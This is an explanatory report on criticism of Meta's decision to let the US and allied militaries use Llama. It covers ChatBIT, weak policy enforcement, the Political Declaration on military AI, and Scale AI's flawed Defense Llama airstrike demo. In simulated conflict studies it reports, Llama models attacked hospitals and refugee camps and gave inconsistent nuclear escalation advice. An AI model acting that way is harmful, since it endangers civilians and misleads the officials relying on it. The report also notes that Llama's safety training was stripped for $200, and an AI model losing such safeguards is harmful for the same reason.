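The NATO case weakens Meta's argument that sensitive work calls for a model the customer can download. NATO was willing to depend on an outside AI provider to find flaws in software, presumably because the provider had stronger models for the job and much of the code was not secret. Meta's argument is more convincing for intelligence reports and war plans, which a ministry may have no acceptable way to send to an outside provider. The case doesn't show that NATO considered Llama and rejected it. NATO may use Llama for other work, and OpenAI can publish a token count partly because it can measure the use of its models, which Meta cannot do for Llama.

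## What do critics object to, and what are the replies?

Most of the published criticism dates from November 2024, when Meta made its exception for the United States. The extension to France, Japan and other allies ten months later seems to have drawn much less comment. But those governments got the same loosely worded permission, so the objections apply to them too.

### The ban restrains only those who obey it

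On 1 November 2024, three days before Clegg's post, Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). It reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. The evidence was a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

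The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Reuters called the base model Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023, when only the first version existed. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. The terms of both Llama 1 and Llama 2 ruled out military use.

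The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this or say whether the tool had been put into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

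Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are for training a model from scratch, and ChatBIT's developers got the benefit of that training from Meta for free. Dawn's fuller version of the story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), also quotes a Meta spokesperson, who called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

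Later that month, Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* argued that the Acceptable Use Policy "has no teeth". Its author asked Meta how it enforced the terms, received no answer and could find no public case of enforcement. The models' safety training is not much of an obstacle either, according to the article, which cites a study that put the cost of removing it from Llama 2 at $200.

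The critics are right about enforcement, but that is a weak argument against the exception. If the ban never stopped the Chinese army, it mostly held back companies and ministries that respect contracts, including those of America's allies. Letting them use Llama gives China nothing it did not already have. China's army also has less reason to want Llama now that the best Chinese open models are ahead of the American ones. The objection is stronger against Meta's decision to publish weights at all, though the Transformer article accepts that the benefits of publishing them might outweigh the harms.

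### A rule waived within three days

Meta cited its military-use ban against the Chinese army on a Friday, then announced an exception for the US military the following Monday. Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told IEEE Spectrum that this showed "a lot of the guardrails" around such models "are fluid". The centre's notice of the interview, *Meta Opens Its AI Models for the (U.S.) Military* (2024), also quotes him saying that the US election could reset the conversation "in unusual ways".

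Other critics thought the timing was deliberate. Transformer called the announcement "a clear attempt to distract from the issue". Gizmodo also suspected a connection in *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America*, but noted there was no sign that Meta was directly involved in the Chinese work.

Meta can hardly have devised the whole policy over a weekend. Scale AI was ready to announce Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for military and intelligence users, at about the same time as Clegg's post. Scale AI said it had trained the model on a vast dataset that included military doctrine and international humanitarian law, which would have taken much longer than three days. It must therefore have started this work while the ban still nominally applied to everyone.

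This makes the Reuters report a less likely cause of the exception, though it may have influenced when Meta announced it. But it also strengthens Brooks's complaint, because when Montgomery cited the policy against China, an American contractor was already doing the kind of work the policy forbids, presumably with Meta's knowledge.

Meta's defenders can reply that a policy may treat users differently, as arms export rules routinely do when they allow a manufacturer to sell to one government and not to another. Clegg favoured the United States and its allies partly for their commitment to international law. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) adds that some civilian safeguards, such as discouraging users from killing people, make no sense for an army, but warns that removing all civilian safeguards without suitable replacements could have severe consequences.

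That would be a good defence if Meta had written the distinction into its rules. Its policy still bans military use by anyone, and Meta has published no replacement safeguards for the governments it exempts. A company that wants to know which uses Meta will tolerate has to follow its announcements, which Meta could later reverse.

### Nobody at Meta checks what governments do

Meta has no say in how governments use Llama, and Clegg and Kaplan both left responsibility for that use to the countries themselves. Both also cited principles that the United States and many of its allies had accepted in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

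The United States launched the declaration at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is two pages long and lists ten measures. Endorsing states say they will:

- review the legality of their military AI and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses;
- reduce unintended bias, and train staff to understand a system's limits so that they do not trust its output too readily;
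- give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously throughout its life;
- make its data sources, design and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel;
- keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.

States that endorse the declaration promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The declaration provides for no inspector or penalty. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) explains that it is not legally binding.

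All nine of the allied countries that Meta has named endorsed the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Eight are on its list of endorsers, and New Zealand joined in early 2024. New Zealand regards such voluntary initiatives as interim measures on the way to binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. NATO and the EU institutions are not on the list because the declaration is for states.

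One of the measures calls for defence ministries to ensure that their staff can audit the data sources behind a military AI system. This is hard to meet with Llama because Meta does not publish the model's training data. Meta could show the data to governments in confidence, but it has not said publicly that it does.

The declaration was also losing its main sponsor by the time Kaplan cited it. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries attended a State Department meeting where the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says that this process stopped with the change of administration in 2025. In October 2025, a month after Kaplan's post, the United States voted against a UN resolution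 on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. The declaration has no expiry date, so the endorsements presumably stand, but the United States no longer leads efforts to implement it.

Some of the admitted countries have continued to make commitments on military AI without the United States. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed 20 new principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Canada, Germany, France, Britain and South Korea signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The principles are not binding either. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that these summits could take over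 some of the practical training and support that the American declaration used to provide.

Meta's best reply is that in a democracy an army answers to its government, not its software supplier. The White House takes this view of American forces in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Under a June 2026 memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their legal obligations when they use AI. Few voters would want a social media company to approve or reject military operations, and Meta could not do so without seeing the secret data that the ministry downloaded the model to protect.

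But Meta could exercise some oversight without approving individual operations. It could ask governments to describe their intended uses in general terms, publish a list of uses it will not support, or require a test before deployment. It has not publicly announced any of these conditions, so its answer to the objection depends on how well each government supervises itself.

### Language models may be unfit for military decisions

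Scale AI advertised Defense Llama with a picture of an imaginary conversation. In it, a user asked which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building "while minimizing collateral damage". The model suggested three, weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds.

The Intercept (2024) showed this to weapons and targeting experts, who thought the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, pointed out factual errors, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States does not have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said anyone who proposed choosing weapons this way would be "laughed out of the room". N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs an arms research consultancy, thought the answer would be more dangerous in the hands of a non-specialist, who would be less likely to question the technical data. The experts also faulted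 the model for answering at all, because the question left out nearly everything a planner would need to know about the building.

Scale AI replied that the picture only showed that a customised model could respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat a website example as real output. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". Scale AI is right that an advertisement is poor evidence of how the product performs, but this one is better evidence of the company's judgement, because it chose an airstrike as its showcase and apparently did not have an expert check the answer.

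Drinkall (2025) has since tested ordinary Llama models more systematically in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, running 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each simulation, one model played six anonymous nations over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation each turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, military strikes, and attacks on hospitals, refugee camps and other civilian sites.

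| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other models to attack a civilian site at least once. It differed significantly only from Gemini in the number of such attacks. The models hardly differed in how often they struck targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations and power plants.

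Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. No human officers played the same game for comparison, and a real planning system does not have to offer a refugee camp as a target. Still, a ministry that builds on Llama has reason to check whether its fine-tuning has removed the tendency.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models give consistent advice. It put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and asked each question five times. For crisis questions, the options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Llama gave the same answer all five times on 36% of the crisis questions, compared with 43% for the eight models together and 72% for Gemini. On 20% of them, Llama's five answers included both nuclear and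 non-nuclear options.

On arms control questions, where the only choices were to cooperate or not, Llama picked the option listed second about 65% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so a model that responded only to the content would have picked it about half the time. They did not consider this effect a major concern for the study as a whole, but an official who asked Llama this kind of question once could get an answer that depended on the order of the options.

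Some of the inconsistency comes from the test. The researchers used a setting that makes answers vary a good deal by chance. A ministry could choose a steadier one, though steadier advice is not necessarily better. Llama was also far from the most warlike model. Although it chose conventional force more often than any other, Chinese models made the most nuclear threats, and all eight models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells Defense Llama, so the company has helped document the weaknesses of the models it builds on.

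These findings fit earlier research. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) recounts a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models were more aggressive than human national-security experts. In Payne's own simulations, models played the leaders of opposing states in nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues report that under pressure those models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

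Supporters of military AI usually have more modest tasks in mind. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can process more material than people, and do it faster, for instance by summarising documents. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that supports using them in military decision systems only as aids to a human operator. Most of the Llama projects Meta has publicised are of this kind, such as condensing maintenance manuals and searching company data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that even routine uses such as coding and resolving IT tickets can put defence infrastructure at risk.

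The evidence is a good reason to keep Llama away from decisions about targets and escalation, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of a repair workshop, where a technician can check its answers against the manual. Meta's permission covers both uses, and outsiders probably can't test the versions that governments fine-tune on secret data.

### People who never agreed to contribute

Clegg credited open source with faster innovation and better products "thanks to the contributions of thousands of developers around the world". Many of those developers worked with Llama when its published terms banned military use. Some may have improved tools or shared fine-tuned versions believing that armies could not lawfully use them, and Meta did not ask them before making the exception.

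Contributors to most open-source software have less cause to complain about military use, because standard licences allow any use and contributors can know this from the start. Developers who built on Llama had a written ban to rely on, but the licence never promised that Meta would enforce the ban or keep it in later versions. Someone who just runs Llama at home contributes nothing to an army by doing so, since Meta does not receive the inputs or outputs.

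People whose writing and personal details end up in training data have a different complaint. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that commercial models often contain personal information about civilians, which can then feed into military surveillance and targeting. It finds no method that reliably prevents this, with or without fine-tuning. The paper covers commercial models in general and doesn't show that anyone has used Llama this way. But Meta's secrecy about its training data makes it hard for people to find out whether Llama contains information about them, and an exception for armies gives them no way to opt out.

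### Allies come to depend on an American supplier

Control of access to American AI was a concern at the July 2026 NATO summit in Ankara. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on Politico's reporting to describe a dispute about models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists. The US government decided which allies could use them. It had alternated between export controls and wider access, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations. EU institutions openly demanded access, while European allies were also building their own defence AI.

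The Pentagon has similar worries about its own suppliers. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), its research chief, Emil Michael, said in March 2026 his core concern about Anthropic was that military users might come to depend too heavily on a single untrustworthy tool. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that the White House intends the June memorandum to give companies less freedom to interrupt or modify AI services during national security missions. A German or Japanese ministry has no comparable power over an American company or the American government.

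Open weights offer strong protection against this danger. If the US government blocked exports, a copy of Llama on a French military server would keep working, while a ministry that used Mythos through an online service could lose access overnight. Of the American products on offer, a downloaded model best fits European hopes for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run and control itself.

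The protection has limits, however. A downloaded model does not improve, so the ministry still needs Meta for a better one. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta trained the open Muse Glimmer series by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. It also reported that the larger model was proprietary at the time. Meta could therefore stop releasing new open models while continuing to develop its own. Llama's users also rely on Meta not to enforce the military-use clause.

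An ally that runs Llama on Amazon's servers does not depend on Meta to keep the model working, but it does depend on another American company. Amazon is one of the suppliers on Kaplan's list, and in September 2026 its cloud business became the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members, as Tucker (2026) reported in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*.

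None of the governments that Meta admitted in September 2025 appears to have publicly welcomed the offer, turned it down or said whether it worried about dependence. Stanciuc quotes one official on the Ankara summit, the Estonian cyber ambassador Helen Popp, who wanted NATO to adapt to AI and use its capabilities before NATO's adversaries did. Estonia is one of the NATO members that Meta has not named.
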